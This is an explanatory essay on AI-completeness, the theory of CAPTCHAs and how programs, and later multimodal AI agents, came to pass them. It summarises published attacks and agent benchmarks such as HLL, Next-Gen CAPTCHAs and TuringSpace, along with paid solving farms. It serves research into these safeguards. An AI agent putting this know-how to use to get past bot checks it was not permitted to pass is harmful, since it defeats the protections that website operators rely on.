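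The usual solution is to allow only conversions too weak to solve the problems themselves. For P, theorists often require the converter's working memory to be proportional to log *n* for an input of *n* bits. When *n* is a million, log *n* is about twenty. Theorists strongly believe, but have not proved, that such a converter cannot solve every problem in P.

Yampolskiy's reduction from written questions to speech does well by this standard. Text-to-speech software can pronounce a question about toy boxes and pens without being able to answer it, so the oracle has to do the difficult part. This makes understanding speech at least as hard as answering written questions, but it does not establish whether either is as hard as everything else people do.

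### Tasks small enough for a table

Weak converters do not solve another problem. Polynomial time describes how effort grows with the size of the input, but many human tasks have a largest possible input. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, as Aaronson points out, but that number is a constant because the board's size is fixed. Chess on an ordinary board is therefore an easy problem by the formal definition.

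Yampolskiy's reason for excluding chess also applies to any conversation short enough for people to have. Aaronson's table of every possible conversation is finite because he supposes that two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before deciding whether the other is conscious. Nobody could build the table, but it would satisfy a definition that requires only that some program exist.

One could let the length of the conversation in a Turing test grow without limit, as theorists do with the size of a chessboard. Aaronson doubts this makes sense, because the test compares programs with humans, whose capacity for conversation is finite.

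The claim would therefore have to be about practical efficiency, that no program below a certain size, running within a certain time, can do the task unless it can also be used for all the others. Aaronson suggests a size limit that rules out the table: the program must be small enough to run on a physical system with about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections between them, roughly the scale of a human brain.

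Nobody knows how to prove such a claim, and theorists cannot yet prove even that P differs from NP. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for the related conjecture that every program able to pass the Turing test needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the test. That conjecture is false if the brain works like an efficient computer.

### Efficient solutions without general intelligence

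Šekrst raises a different objection. She argues that efficient solutions to AI-complete problems would not settle whether the resulting program had general intelligence. Philosophers distinguish *weak AI*, which simulates understanding, from *strong AI*, which really understands. She draws on John Searle's argument that a computer merely following rules for manipulating symbols could convince Chinese speakers that it knew their language.

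Reductions cannot resolve this objection because they deal only with inputs and outputs. Yampolskiy seems to have recognised this limit. According to Šekrst, he later proposed a separate class of *consciousness-complete* problems, for which the human oracle returns no output and only enters a new mental state.

Aaronson describes a reply that many of Searle's critics have made. A table of stored remarks might understand nothing, but a compact program could not store all its replies, so it would presumably need to represent abstract concepts and have some ability to learn and reason. This is a good reason to expect more from an efficient program than from a table, but it is not a proof. Aaronson declines to take a position on whether efficiency could make the difference between having a mind and lacking one.

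How much the objection matters depends on how someone uses the term AI-complete. A company that wants letters translated and contracts checked will not care whether its program understands them. But anyone who takes AI-completeness to mean that the program has something like a human mind needs an argument for that, and none of the definitions provides one.

Šekrst also points out that people rarely solve hard problems exactly. In psychology experiments, people given travelling salesperson problems found routes close to the best known ones, without any guarantee of finding the shortest. A problem that is very hard in its worst cases can also be manageable in the cases that come up in practice. The computer scientists Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that finding the best values for even a three-node neural network is NP-hard, yet engineers routinely train much larger networks well enough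 to be useful.

This matters for reductions because they assume a solver that is always right. Suppose a program correctly answers 95% of the questions people normally ask. Converting photographs into questions may produce very strange questions, and the program may get most of those wrong. Its success on ordinary questions would not help it with photographs in that case.

### What a better definition would need

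A better definition would need weak converters, explicit limits on program size and speed, and reductions that turn typical cases of one task into typical cases of another. It would also need to specify what counts as human-level performance, which HumanBest and HumanAverage do not settle.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level" cannot define anything by itself, because people differ in ability, education and access to tools. In his framework, anyone claiming that a system is generally intelligent has to specify a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. He proves that a system can qualify under one mix of tasks and fail under another.

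For example, suppose a system must succeed on at least 95% of tasks. If someone changes the mix so that 6% consists of a task the system always fails, it can succeed on at most 94% and no longer qualifies. Majumdar's proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows, here 5%, although he says that arbitrarily small changes can have this effect. Smaller changes can disqualify a system already close to the limit, but not one that almost never fails. The theorem supports stating the mix of tasks more strongly than it supports the idea that general intelligence is fragile.

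The choice of tasks also matters for proofs that human-like AI is impossible. In 2024 researchers published what they called the Ingenia Theorem, which concerns learning from examples of situations paired with behaviour. The learner must find a program, no longer than a given length, whose behaviour is acceptable noticeably more often than chance. They argued that this is intractable because a problem already known to be intractable reduces to it, and concluded that nobody can obtain a human-like AI this way. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) disputes the result. Proving that arbitrary patterns of behaviour are intractable to learn would not be enough, because human behaviour may have regularities that make it easier to learn. A proof would have to specify those regularities or show that they do not help.

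Panigrahy and Sharan set a much stricter standard in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025). They prove that, under their definitions, a system that is both accurate and trusted cannot have human-level reasoning. For example, they suggest that a system that is good at chess but struggles with certain positions that most human players can solve without much difficulty arguably does not reason at a human level. A system could fail on a few such positions and still meet a standard based on average performance, so their theorem does not rule out systems that meet Majumdar's kind of definition.

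*A Definition of AGI* (2025) doesn't use reductions. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides general intelligence into broad abilities, splits those into narrower ones such as induction and associative memory, and combines the test results into a score from 0% to 100%. This is much easier to apply than HumanBest, because researchers can give the tests to a machine. But a high score for one ability implies nothing about the others. To show that one ability was AI-complete, someone would have to take a machine that did well on that ability alone and get it to do well on all the others using only simple conversions.

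## How a CAPTCHA turns the gap between people and programs into a test

A website can keep programs out by setting a task that its visitors can do and current programs can't, whether or not the task requires human-level intelligence. In 1996 the cryptographer Moni Naor proposed in *Verification of a human in the loop* that a web service should set each user such a task before processing a request. He wanted problems that people find easy but that the best known programs fail a noticeable fraction of the time. He thought the same idea could also help against junk mail.

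In *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs of Access*, Yampolskiy (2012) lists the other properties Naor wanted. A computer should be able to generate many problems with their solutions. People should be able to answer quickly, with few mistakes, by choosing from a menu or typing a few characters. Each problem should have a short description and take up little of the screen. Programs should fail often even if their programmers know exactly how the test generates its problems.

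The search engine AltaVista introduced a working test in 1997. Its users could submit pages that its own software had missed, and a page ranked higher if more pages linked to it. Some site owners therefore wrote programs that submitted thousands of pages linking to their sites. AltaVista's researchers added a step that required users to type slightly distorted characters. False entries immediately fell by 95%, according to *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?* (Robinson, 2002). The researchers had aimed only to defeat the text-reading software sold at the time.

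Programs could also vote in online polls. *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically* (von Ahn, Blum and Langford, 2004) describes a November 1999 poll on which American university had the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program to vote for their school, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

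In September 2000 Udi Manber, the chief scientist at Yahoo, told computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon that programs were advertising in the company's chat rooms and opening free email accounts by the hundred to send spam. The cryptographer Manuel Blum and his student Luis von Ahn, who had not heard of AltaVista's test, led a group that designed puzzles to stop these programs. They called such a puzzle a *CAPTCHA*, for "Completely Automated Public Turing Test to Tell Computers and Humans Apart". A computer judges the answers, whereas Turing's original test has a human judge.

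One of their first puzzles, Gimpy, showed seven distorted, overlapping words from a dictionary of 850 and asked the user to type any three. Typing three different dictionary words at random would succeed about once in three million tries. Yahoo adopted a single-word version because Manber feared that the full puzzle would drive away too many customers.

### A precise definition

The group wanted to prove that passing a CAPTCHA was as hard as solving some recognised problem in AI. This required an exact definition of a hard AI problem. In April 2002 Blum told Robinson that they had decided not to look for one, but they published one a year later.

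Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues begin their 2003 paper *CAPTCHA* by conceding that nobody can prove that every program will fail a test that people pass. If the brain is a machine, it is already running a program that passes. So, as cryptographers do, they assume that programs cannot do much better on a certain problem than the best existing ones, and prove that anyone who broke the test would disprove that assumption.

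"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" defines an AI problem as a triple (*S*, *D*, *f*). For reading distorted words, *S* is the set of pictures the computer might show, *D* gives the probability of each picture, and *f* gives the word in it. The definition also requires that some fraction of people can answer correctly with probability above a chosen level δ, with no limit on how long they take.

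A program is a *(δ, τ) solution* if it takes at most τ steps on any picture and answers correctly with probability at least δ on pictures drawn according to *D*. The problem is *(δ, τ)-hard* if no current program is a (δ, τ) solution and AI researchers agree that one is hard to find. Suppose δ is 0.5 and τ is the number of steps a computer can take in ten seconds. Reading the words is then hard if no current program can read at least half of them correctly, taking at most ten seconds on each, and AI researchers agree that such a program is hard to find.

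A test is *(α, β)-human executable* if at least a fraction α of people each have a probability greater than β of passing it. Only an experiment can establish this, and the result depends on who takes part. For example, a test that relies on telling colours apart will have a lower α in a group with many colour-blind people.

An *(α, β, η)-CAPTCHA* is a human-executable test for which there is a (δ, τ)-hard AI problem and a procedure, called a reduction, that turns any program passing the test more than a fraction η of the time into a (δ, τ) solution to that problem. A CAPTCHA needs a reduction from only one AI problem, whereas Yampolskiy's definition of AI-completeness requires reductions from all of them. A program that passes a CAPTCHA may therefore be unable to solve other AI problems.

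Often the reduction is trivial because the test and the problem are the same. One of the group's puzzles showed a distorted picture of an animal with twenty possible names. Any program that chose the right name often enough had solved the problem of naming those pictures. If all the animals were equally common, guessing would succeed 5% of the time, so only a higher rate would be of interest.

A test called MATCHA needed a real reduction from its underlying problem, which is to find the original of a distorted picture in a public collection. People can recognise the original when they see it, but they would take far too long to search a large collection. MATCHA instead shows one picture from the collection beside a distorted one and asks whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. A coin toss decides whether the pair matches. The user passes by saying "same" to a matching pair, fails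 by giving any wrong answer, and gets another round after correctly saying "different".

Anyone with a program that passes MATCHA can use it to find the original of a distorted picture in the collection. They pair the distorted picture with each original and choose at random among the pairs the program labels as the same. Von Ahn and colleagues prove that if the collection has *N* pictures and the program passes with probability η, this finds the right original with probability at least η / (1 + 2*N*(1 − η)).

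For a thousand pictures, the theorem guarantees that a program that passes MATCHA 99.9% of the time can be used to find the right picture at least 33% of the time. If the program passes 90% of the time, the guaranteed rate is only 0.45%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The rate is so low because such a program might wrongly match as many as 200 of the other pictures, with no way to tell the right one from them. The theorem therefore guarantees little unless a program passes MATCHA almost always.

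### Public code and ready-made answers

By definition, a CAPTCHA must work even against an attacker who knows everything about it except the random choices the computer makes each time. To explain why, von Ahn and colleagues imagine a test whose owner has a large secret book in English. The test-taker sees either a paragraph from the book or one written by the best text-generating program, and must say whether it makes sense. No program in 2003 could write a whole paragraph that made sense, so the test might have distinguished people from programs. But an attacker who obtained the book could write a program that passed by looking up the paragraphs, which would require no progress in AI.

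One of the group's puzzles, PIX, had this fault. It displayed six pictures of the same kind of object from a labelled collection, and the user had to name the object. Because the collection was public, a program could find the pictures in it and copy the label. The designers fixed this by randomly distorting each picture before displaying it, so that a simple search would no longer find it.

Blum gave Robinson two practical reasons for not keeping the collection secret. Someone could break into the computer that stored it, and anyone who solved enough puzzles would gradually learn what was in it.

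The computer also needs to have the answer to each question, since it marks the replies with no person present. It therefore starts from the answer. It picks a word, draws it and distorts the drawing, which is easy, and the user has to recover the word from the distorted drawing. Cryptographers use multiplication in a similar way, because a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

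Many hard tasks don't have an easy direction like this. A computer can collect new photographs from the web, but if it can't tell what they show, it can't grade the answers. The group also wanted a CAPTCHA based on understanding text, partly because people who can neither see nor hear can't take a test made of pictures or sounds. But programs were about as bad at writing sensible text as at judging it. A person can write a puzzle like Bar-Hillel's "The box was in the pen", but a program that composed new ones and knew the answers would probably need much of the knowledge that the puzzle was supposed to test. So a CAPTCHA could use the much narrower skill of reading distorted words, but not language understanding, a standard example of an AI-complete problem.

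### Repeating the test

A single test does not have to separate people from programs very well, because the computer can repeat it. Suppose a person passes 90% of the time and the best program 10%. If the computer sets two tests and requires a pass on both, the program's chance falls to 1%, but the person's also falls, to 81%. Setting more tests and allowing some mistakes works better.

With five tests and a pass mark of three, the probability that a person passes the first three and fails the last two is 0.9³ × 0.1², or about 0.7%. Three passes and two failures can occur in ten orders, so the probability of exactly three passes is about 7.3%. Adding 32.8% for exactly four passes and 59.0% for five gives the person a 99.1% chance of reaching the pass mark. The same calculation gives the program a 0.9% chance. In general, the probability of passing exactly *i* out of *m* tests is C(*m*, *i*)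 *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ᵐ⁻ⁱ, where *p* is the probability of passing each test and C(*m*, *i*) is the number of possible orders.

Repetition works much less well against a program that passes a single test 70% of the time:

| Passes required out of five | Person at 90% | Program at 70% | Program at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.1% | 84% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 92% | 53% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% | 0.001% |

Raising the pass mark keeps out more programs but also more people. To admit 99% of such people and only 1% of attempts by the better program, a site would need about eighty tests, which is too many to ask of someone opening an email account.

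This method of increasing a difference in success rates is called *gap amplification*. If *g* is the gap between the person's and the program's success rates on a single test, the person will on average pass *m* × *g* more tests out of *m*. Luck also moves each score up or down, but by an amount that grows only as √*m*. The difference stands out once *m* × *g* is several times √*m*, so *m* must be at least several times 1/*g*². Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of tests needed. Von Ahn and colleagues give the number as O(ln(1/ε)/*g*²), where ε is the error the site will tolerate on each side, and note that far fewer tests are sometimes enough.

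Once the gap between people and programs is zero, giving more tests won't help tell them apart, because both have the same chance of passing whatever the pass mark. If programs become better than people, a site can't rely on rejecting anyone who makes too few mistakes, because a program can make mistakes on purpose.

The calculation assumes that each test is given after the previous one is answered and uses new random choices. Setting all the tests at once is harder to analyse. Repetition does not help people who find a single test difficult. Someone with poor eyesight who passes one test 20% of the time will pass at least three out of five only 6% of the time. In the formal result, β rises towards one and η falls towards zero, but α, the fraction of people whom the test suits, stays the same.

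Even a small pass rate can be useful to a spammer, because programs can make so many attempts. At a 10% pass rate, ten thousand attempts yield about a thousand accounts. The five-test version cuts that to about 86. To reduce it further, a site must give human visitors more work or limit the number of attempts.

### The "win-win" claim

The designers argued that they would gain something whether or not anyone broke their tests. An unbroken CAPTCHA lets websites tell people from programs, and any program that passes one solves an AI problem. Von Ahn told Robinson that the group wanted people to break its puzzles. Another member, Nick Hopper, suggested that better vision programs could help scan the whole Library of Congress, and that programs that pick out speech from noise could improve hearing aids.

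The 2003 paper proves one version of this claim as a theorem, in which solving the problem provides a way to send secret messages in ordinary pictures. Two people share a key that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each kind of animal, and the assignment changes with every picture. To send a 1, the sender picks a picture at random and sends it if its animal stands for 1. Otherwise she picks a second picture and sends that one, whatever it stands for. An eavesdropper sees what looks like a random series of animal pictures.

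An opponent may distort every picture to try to destroy hidden messages, so the receiver needs a program that can still recognise the animals. If the program is right 80% of the time and there are twenty equally common animals, each picture carries the intended bit 69% of the time. The sender therefore repeats each bit over about a hundred pictures, and the receiver takes the majority. People could recognise the animals, but they would take too long to sort a hundred pictures for every bit.

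The claim assumes that only a program can defeat a CAPTCHA. Account abuse at Yahoo kept increasing after the company introduced its test, and Manber told Robinson that some companies seemed to be using people who spent hours a day opening accounts. The test let these people through because it was designed to let humans pass, so Yahoo lost its protection without any advance in AI. Manber said he really needed a way to tell that many sign-ups came from the same person.

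A program that passes may have solved only a very narrow problem. The reduction covers the pictures that one test produces, in the same proportions, and a programmer can exploit any peculiarity of those pictures. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley who examined the puzzles for the group, thought that someone could write a special program for each one, but that it would be a waste of time because a simple change to the puzzle would defeat the program.

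Malik and a colleague later wrote a program that usually passed Yahoo's test. Von Ahn and colleagues welcomed it as progress in reading text generally, but admitted they had no proof that such a program could read words distorted in other ways. The win-win claim is therefore strongest when the test covers a wide variety of examples and the underlying problem is useful in its own right. The claim also assumes that whoever solves the problem will publish the solution, as Malik did, but a spammer would have good reason to keep it secret.

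### Hardness by agreement

The definition relies on the opinion of AI researchers, which Yampolskiy calls "democratic consensus". Von Ahn and colleagues point out that cryptography also depends on agreement. Many encryption systems are secure only if nobody can factor very large numbers quickly, which cryptographers assume but have not proved.

They conceded that hard AI problems are a more doubtful foundation than the assumption that P differs from NP, since many AI researchers, and Blum himself, expected programs to solve all such problems eventually. But they thought hard AI problems might be safer to rely on than factoring, which a quantum computer could do quickly. Two cryptographers had already designed a non-quantum machine that could factor 1,024-bit numbers, using about ten million dollars' worth of materials.

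If 1,024-bit numbers become too easy to factor, cryptographers can switch to 2,048-bit numbers. An AI problem can't be made harder this way. A site can only repeat the test, which helps only while some gap between people and programs remains. But a CAPTCHA has to resist programs for only a few minutes, whereas an encrypted letter may have to stay secret for decades, even from programs that nobody has written yet. When a program breaks a CAPTCHA, the site can switch to another problem, and accounts opened earlier are unaffected.

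The comparison with factoring is also too generous because the problems behind the CAPTCHAs were new. Mathematicians had been trying to factor large numbers for centuries, so their failure was at least some evidence of difficulty. The 2003 paper acknowledges that nobody had previously stated the CAPTCHA problems precisely or published them as challenges, so there was no way to know how long they would stay unsolved. Researchers could see existing programs fail, but their agreement that a better one would be hard to find was largely a guess.

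Mathematicians can also disagree, as they have about the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a version of the satisfiability problem in which each condition lists three alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Trying every combination of true and false for *n* statements takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed *c* greater than zero. If *c* were 0.1, ten more statements would double this minimum.

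Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed this hypothesis or a stronger version of it. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow granted that nobody could be completely confident of the stronger version but said that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon.

AI refuted both versions in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October. Both companies checked their results in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. In OpenAI's method, the exponent grows like *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which is smaller than *cn* for any fixed *c* > 0 once *n* is large enough.

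Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the results that relied on the hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true. The new method also does not help with every problem in NP. For example, translating a travelling salesperson problem into 3-SAT creates so many extra statements that the advantage disappears.

Other assumptions have held up better. Fortnow's 2016 post also listed the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to certain problems are hard to find. In *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow reported that OpenAI's AI had proved it. P versus NP remains open, and in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow wrote that he expects no proof in his lifetime from people or machines.

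Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% when AI proved an algebraic relative of the conjecture. He evidently considered the failure of one assumption only weak evidence about the other.

A program that reads distorted words is useful to a spammer as soon as it works, and the website then has to find another problem that people still solve better than programs. By contrast, OpenAI's claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) has no practical effect on anyone solving satisfiability problems. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ statements and conditions, far more than any computer could store.

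## How programs came to pass CAPTCHAs

Websites have used four main kinds of CAPTCHA since 1997. They asked visitors to read distorted text, then to recognise objects in photographs, then to solve small logic puzzles, and most recently to complete tasks that take several clicks or drags. Each kind relied on something programs could not do at the time. Programs now pass the first three often enough to make them poor protection, and people still clearly outperform programs only on some tests of the fourth.

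### Distorted text

Software could already read clean print, so text puzzles relied on its inability to separate letters that touched or had lines running through them. In 2003 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik published an attack on the Carnegie Mellon puzzles. Their program read 92% of the single-word puzzles of the kind Yahoo used, and gave three correct words in 33% of the harder Gimpy puzzles. Even Gimpy would not have kept spammers out for long, because a program that passes a third of the time needs only three attempts, on average, to open an account.

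Designers distorted the text more heavily, and this worked for about ten years. In 2013, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google took a neural network they had designed to read house numbers in street photographs and trained it on distorted text. It correctly read 99.8% of the hardest category of puzzles from reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service. Designers had relied on programs having trouble separating the letters, but this network could read the text without separating them first.

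By then the puzzles were harder for people than for programs. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) compared the results of 1,400 people, who solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the types used on popular websites, with those of the best attacks other researchers had published. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and got 50% to 84% right, depending on the type, while programs took less than a second and got 99.8% right. Across all the types with figures for both, people scored 50% to 85% and programs 85% to 100%. The people and the programs did not attempt the same puzzles, so small differences mean little, but the difference on distorted text is large. Of the 200 popular websites the researchers inspected, 14 still used distorted text.

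### Photographs in a grid

In 2014 Google introduced a version of reCAPTCHA that could ask visitors to recognise objects. A visitor sees nine photographs, or one photograph cut into sixteen squares, and clicks every photograph or square that contains, say, a fire hydrant. The designers assumed that programs could not recognise everyday objects in varied scenes, which had been true for most of the history of computer vision.

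*CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists the attacks that followed. The first large one, in 2016, solved 70.78% of the image challenges, and a later program solved 83.25%. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer reported in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) that they had solved 100%. They also found no significant difference in how many challenges people and programs had to solve to pass.

Ten years after leading the 2016 attack, Suphannee Sivakorn tried again with much cheaper tools. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) used free image models on an ordinary laptop, without training them on CAPTCHAs, and passed 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions. The models were not especially good at the grids themselves, getting 58% of one kind and 43.5% of the other completely right on a separate collection of 1,000.

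The session rate is probably so much higher because a wrong answer often brings up another grid instead of ending the session. A program that solves half the grids and gets four tries will pass 94% of the time. Repeating a test helps the program when one success is enough, so it helps a website only if the website counts the failures, as gap amplification does.

### Logic puzzles

The next kind of puzzle required visitors to apply a rule to the pictures. In Bingo, for example, the visitor has to swap two tiles in a grid to complete a line. In other puzzles, the visitor has to add up several dice or turn an object to match another. The designers reasoned that a program might recognise every picture and still not work out what to do with them.

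Multimodal models, which are large language models that take in pictures as well as text, overturned this assumption in about two years. A solver built on GPT-4V, one of the first such models, averaged 63.5% on four types of reasoning puzzle, according to *CaptchaAgent* (2026). In 2025 another solver scored 60.7% across 26 types of CAPTCHA, costing 2.4 cents per puzzle. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, which Liu, Luo and colleagues published in February 2026, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved every puzzle in a test of picking out an animal and 80% to 90% of the Bingo puzzles.

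Liu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the puzzles. Once a program has read the Bingo grid correctly, it has only a limited number of swaps to check against the rule. Computers were good at searching short lists of possibilities long before they could recognize images, so the logic added little protection once programs could read the grid reliably.

Puzzles that researchers generate themselves may make programs look better than they are. *CaptchaMind* (May 2026) describes a model that solved 82.9% of the paper's own test puzzles but 71.0% of 100 collected from live websites. People also still do better when the range of puzzles is wide enough. *CaptchaArena* (September 2026), by Zhang, Fan and colleagues, tested people and models on 20 types of puzzle. People scored 94.1%, a small model trained for the purpose scored 71.7%, and three commercial models, which were not the newest,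 scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. The small model equalled or beat people on four types, and most of its shortfall came from four others.

### Tasks that take several actions

A program that can solve a puzzle in a picture may still fail to carry out the solution on a web page. It has to find the puzzle among everything else on the screen, click or drag in the right place, detect what changed, and keep track of what it has done. The newest tests are designed on the assumption that *multimodal agents*, systems that interpret a screen and operate it, cannot do all of this reliably.

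In June, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption with *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), which contains ten families of interactive CAPTCHA, such as fitting a jigsaw piece or clicking icons in a given order. Each family has a basic version on a clean page and another on a page full of distractions. Five families also have harder versions, and eight have a version that accepts a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags fit the way the puzzle is meant to be solved.

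| Version | Families | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean page | 10 | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Cluttered page | 10 | 79.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| Harder puzzle | 5 | 62.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Behaviour checked | 8 | 23.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |

Clutter lowered the scores of most models but not of GPT-5.4. Harder puzzles had a larger effect than the table shows, because two of these models scored relatively high on a clean page in the five puzzle families that had harder versions. In those five families, harder puzzles lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 98% to 62% and GPT-5.4's from 79% to 37%.

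Claude Opus 4.6's score fell the most when behaviour was checked. It had scored 88.0% on the same eight families without the check. It could evidently still find the answers, so the lower score reflects how it operated the page. The main results include no human scores, so HLL shows where agents fail but not how far behind people they are.

Later models did much better. In October 2026, Song, Peng and colleagues reported in *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* success rates of up to 80.0% for GPT-5.5 and 75.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 on nine families of CAPTCHAs that check behaviour, with additional software controlling the models.

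*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* had instead looked for tasks that agents failed. Liu and colleagues wrote programs to generate many families of puzzles and tested them on Gemini 3 Flash. They kept a family only if the model passed less than 30% of the time and people passed more than 90% of the time, which left 27 families. In one, the user has to find the cube that a flat pattern folds into, and in another, the user has to find the mirror images that are wrong.

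People with a computing background passed 98.8% of these puzzles, taking 31 seconds on average. The best agent, using GPT-5.2, was tested on a subset of 135 puzzles and solved eight (5.9%). The model cost about $3,100 to run.

The filter guaranteed a large gap, so the result does not show that people were this far ahead on interactive tasks generally. But the filter does not fully explain the agents' low scores. Gemini 3 Flash could have scored nearly 30% on every family and still met the condition, but it scored 3.2%. Models from other companies, which played no part in the filtering, also did badly.

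Some of the puzzles were also unfair to agents that work from screenshots. In ten families the pictures move, and some contain shapes that are visible only while they are moving, so no single screenshot shows the answer. GPT-5.2 solved none of the 50 puzzles from these families, but it also solved only eight of the other 85, or about 9%, so the moving pictures were not its main problem.

Eight people without a computing background, including two with a primary-school education and one in their eighties, passed 85.2% of the puzzles. The oldest passed 66.7%. A website that rejected everyone who failed once would turn away about one in seven people like these.

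By September 2026, part of this gap had closed. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained partly on CAPTCHAs that solved 54.5% of the puzzles in 15 of the 27 families. The test excluded the ten families with moving puzzles and two with faulty answer keys. The best general-purpose model tested solved 20.4%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had averaged 90% on HLL's clean pages, solved 2.8%, although here it had to give its whole solution after seeing one screenshot. A high score on one collection of CAPTCHAs is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform on another.

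In the most recent comparison, *TuringSpace* (20 November 2026), Ding, Zhai and colleagues set people and AI models 125 tasks that require an understanding of three-dimensional space, such as dragging a sofa round the corner of a corridor. None of the tasks depends on timing, and every clue appears in a screenshot. People solved 94.1%, GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9%.

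The models usually failed because they misread the picture. One model, given a crooked photograph to straighten, checked its work, judged the photograph level and submitted it three degrees off. None of the failures that Ding and colleagues examined came from clicking in the wrong place. The models ran at a medium setting for how much they reason before acting. At the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra solved 83.2% of the puzzles in one of the three sets.

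The human figure comes from three of the researchers, none of whom had built or reviewed the tasks. If people without a computing background did as much worse here as they did on *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, they would score about 80%, only slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Even with the full 20-point gap, a website would have to set roughly seventy puzzles to admit 99% of people as accurate as the researchers and only 1% of attempts by GPT-6 Astra. At the average human speed of 33 seconds per puzzle, this would take more than half an hour.

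### What breaking the tests achieved

The designers of the first CAPTCHAs had said that if a program broke the test, it would at least have solved an AI problem. Distorted text is the best example in support of this "win-win" claim. Mori and Malik were working on recognising objects in clutter, and Goodfellow's network was built to read addresses for Google's maps, not to solve CAPTCHAs. But the progress in machine vision that broke the test came mostly from work with other aims.

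Two attacks on photograph CAPTCHAs show even more clearly that programs could pass without solving a new vision problem. The 2016 attack used existing services for describing images, and Sivakorn and Gottlieb used models that anyone could already download. Their results also reflect how far computer vision had come and how little it now costs to use.

A program that solves one kind of CAPTCHA can fail on others, as the designers feared. Two agents trained on conventional CAPTCHAs solved only 1.6% and 3.5% of the *TuringSpace* tasks. Programs' reading ability is also less general than the results on distorted text suggest. In April 2026, *Perceptual Gaps* reported that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and several other models could not solve any puzzles in which typed characters form the shapes of larger letters. Newer models may do better.

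The strongest recent evidence for the claim comes from Ding and colleagues, who trained a small model on 55,000 worked solutions to newly generated puzzles. The training raised its score on their test from 1.6% to 33.1%. Its score on questions about videos of real rooms also rose, from 50.5% to 60.4%, and it became better at pointing to the right place in photographs of robots' workspaces. The model had evidently learned something about space that was useful for other tasks. This is close to what von Ahn and his colleagues had hoped for, although here the researchers designed the puzzles for training and published the results, and no website had to lose its protection first.

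Spammers can also pay people to solve the puzzles, which requires no progress in AI. Yahoo suspected this early on, and it later became a business. Searles and colleagues describe "CAPTCHA farms" as sweatshop-like operations that employ people to solve CAPTCHAs for programs. Making the puzzles harder only slows down the paid solvers, along with the website's visitors.

Websites also moved away from the AI problem by judging visitors on their behaviour and history, which is called *behavioural scoring*. The checkbox version of reCAPTCHA examines the visitor's browser, cookies and browsing history, and shows photographs only to visitors who fail this check. Plesner and colleagues found evidence that it relies heavily on cookies and browser history. A later version shows no puzzle at first and gives the website a score from 0.0 (highly suspicious) to 1.0 (very likely human).

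Such a score is not a CAPTCHA in the original sense, because it becomes easier to beat once someone knows what counts towards it. Imitating an ordinary browsing history also does not solve any recognised problem in AI. When visitors fail, a website may ask them to identify what is in photographs, which programs can now do.

The win-win claim therefore held for some research but not for websites. Programs that passed the tests often reflected real advances, though these usually came from other work. When people were paid to solve the tests, websites lost protection and no advance resulted.

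### Proving identity instead of ability

If no quick task separates people from programs, a website can ask for evidence of who or what is visiting. Behavioural scoring already does this in part, since a long browsing history is evidence of a person's past rather than their abilities. A more direct method is to check the visitor's device. In a system Apple introduced in 2022, the company confirms that a request comes from a genuine device, and the website receives a token that it can accept in place of a puzzle. The token does not identify the user. It also does not prove that a person is present, because someone can buy many phones and let programs operate them.

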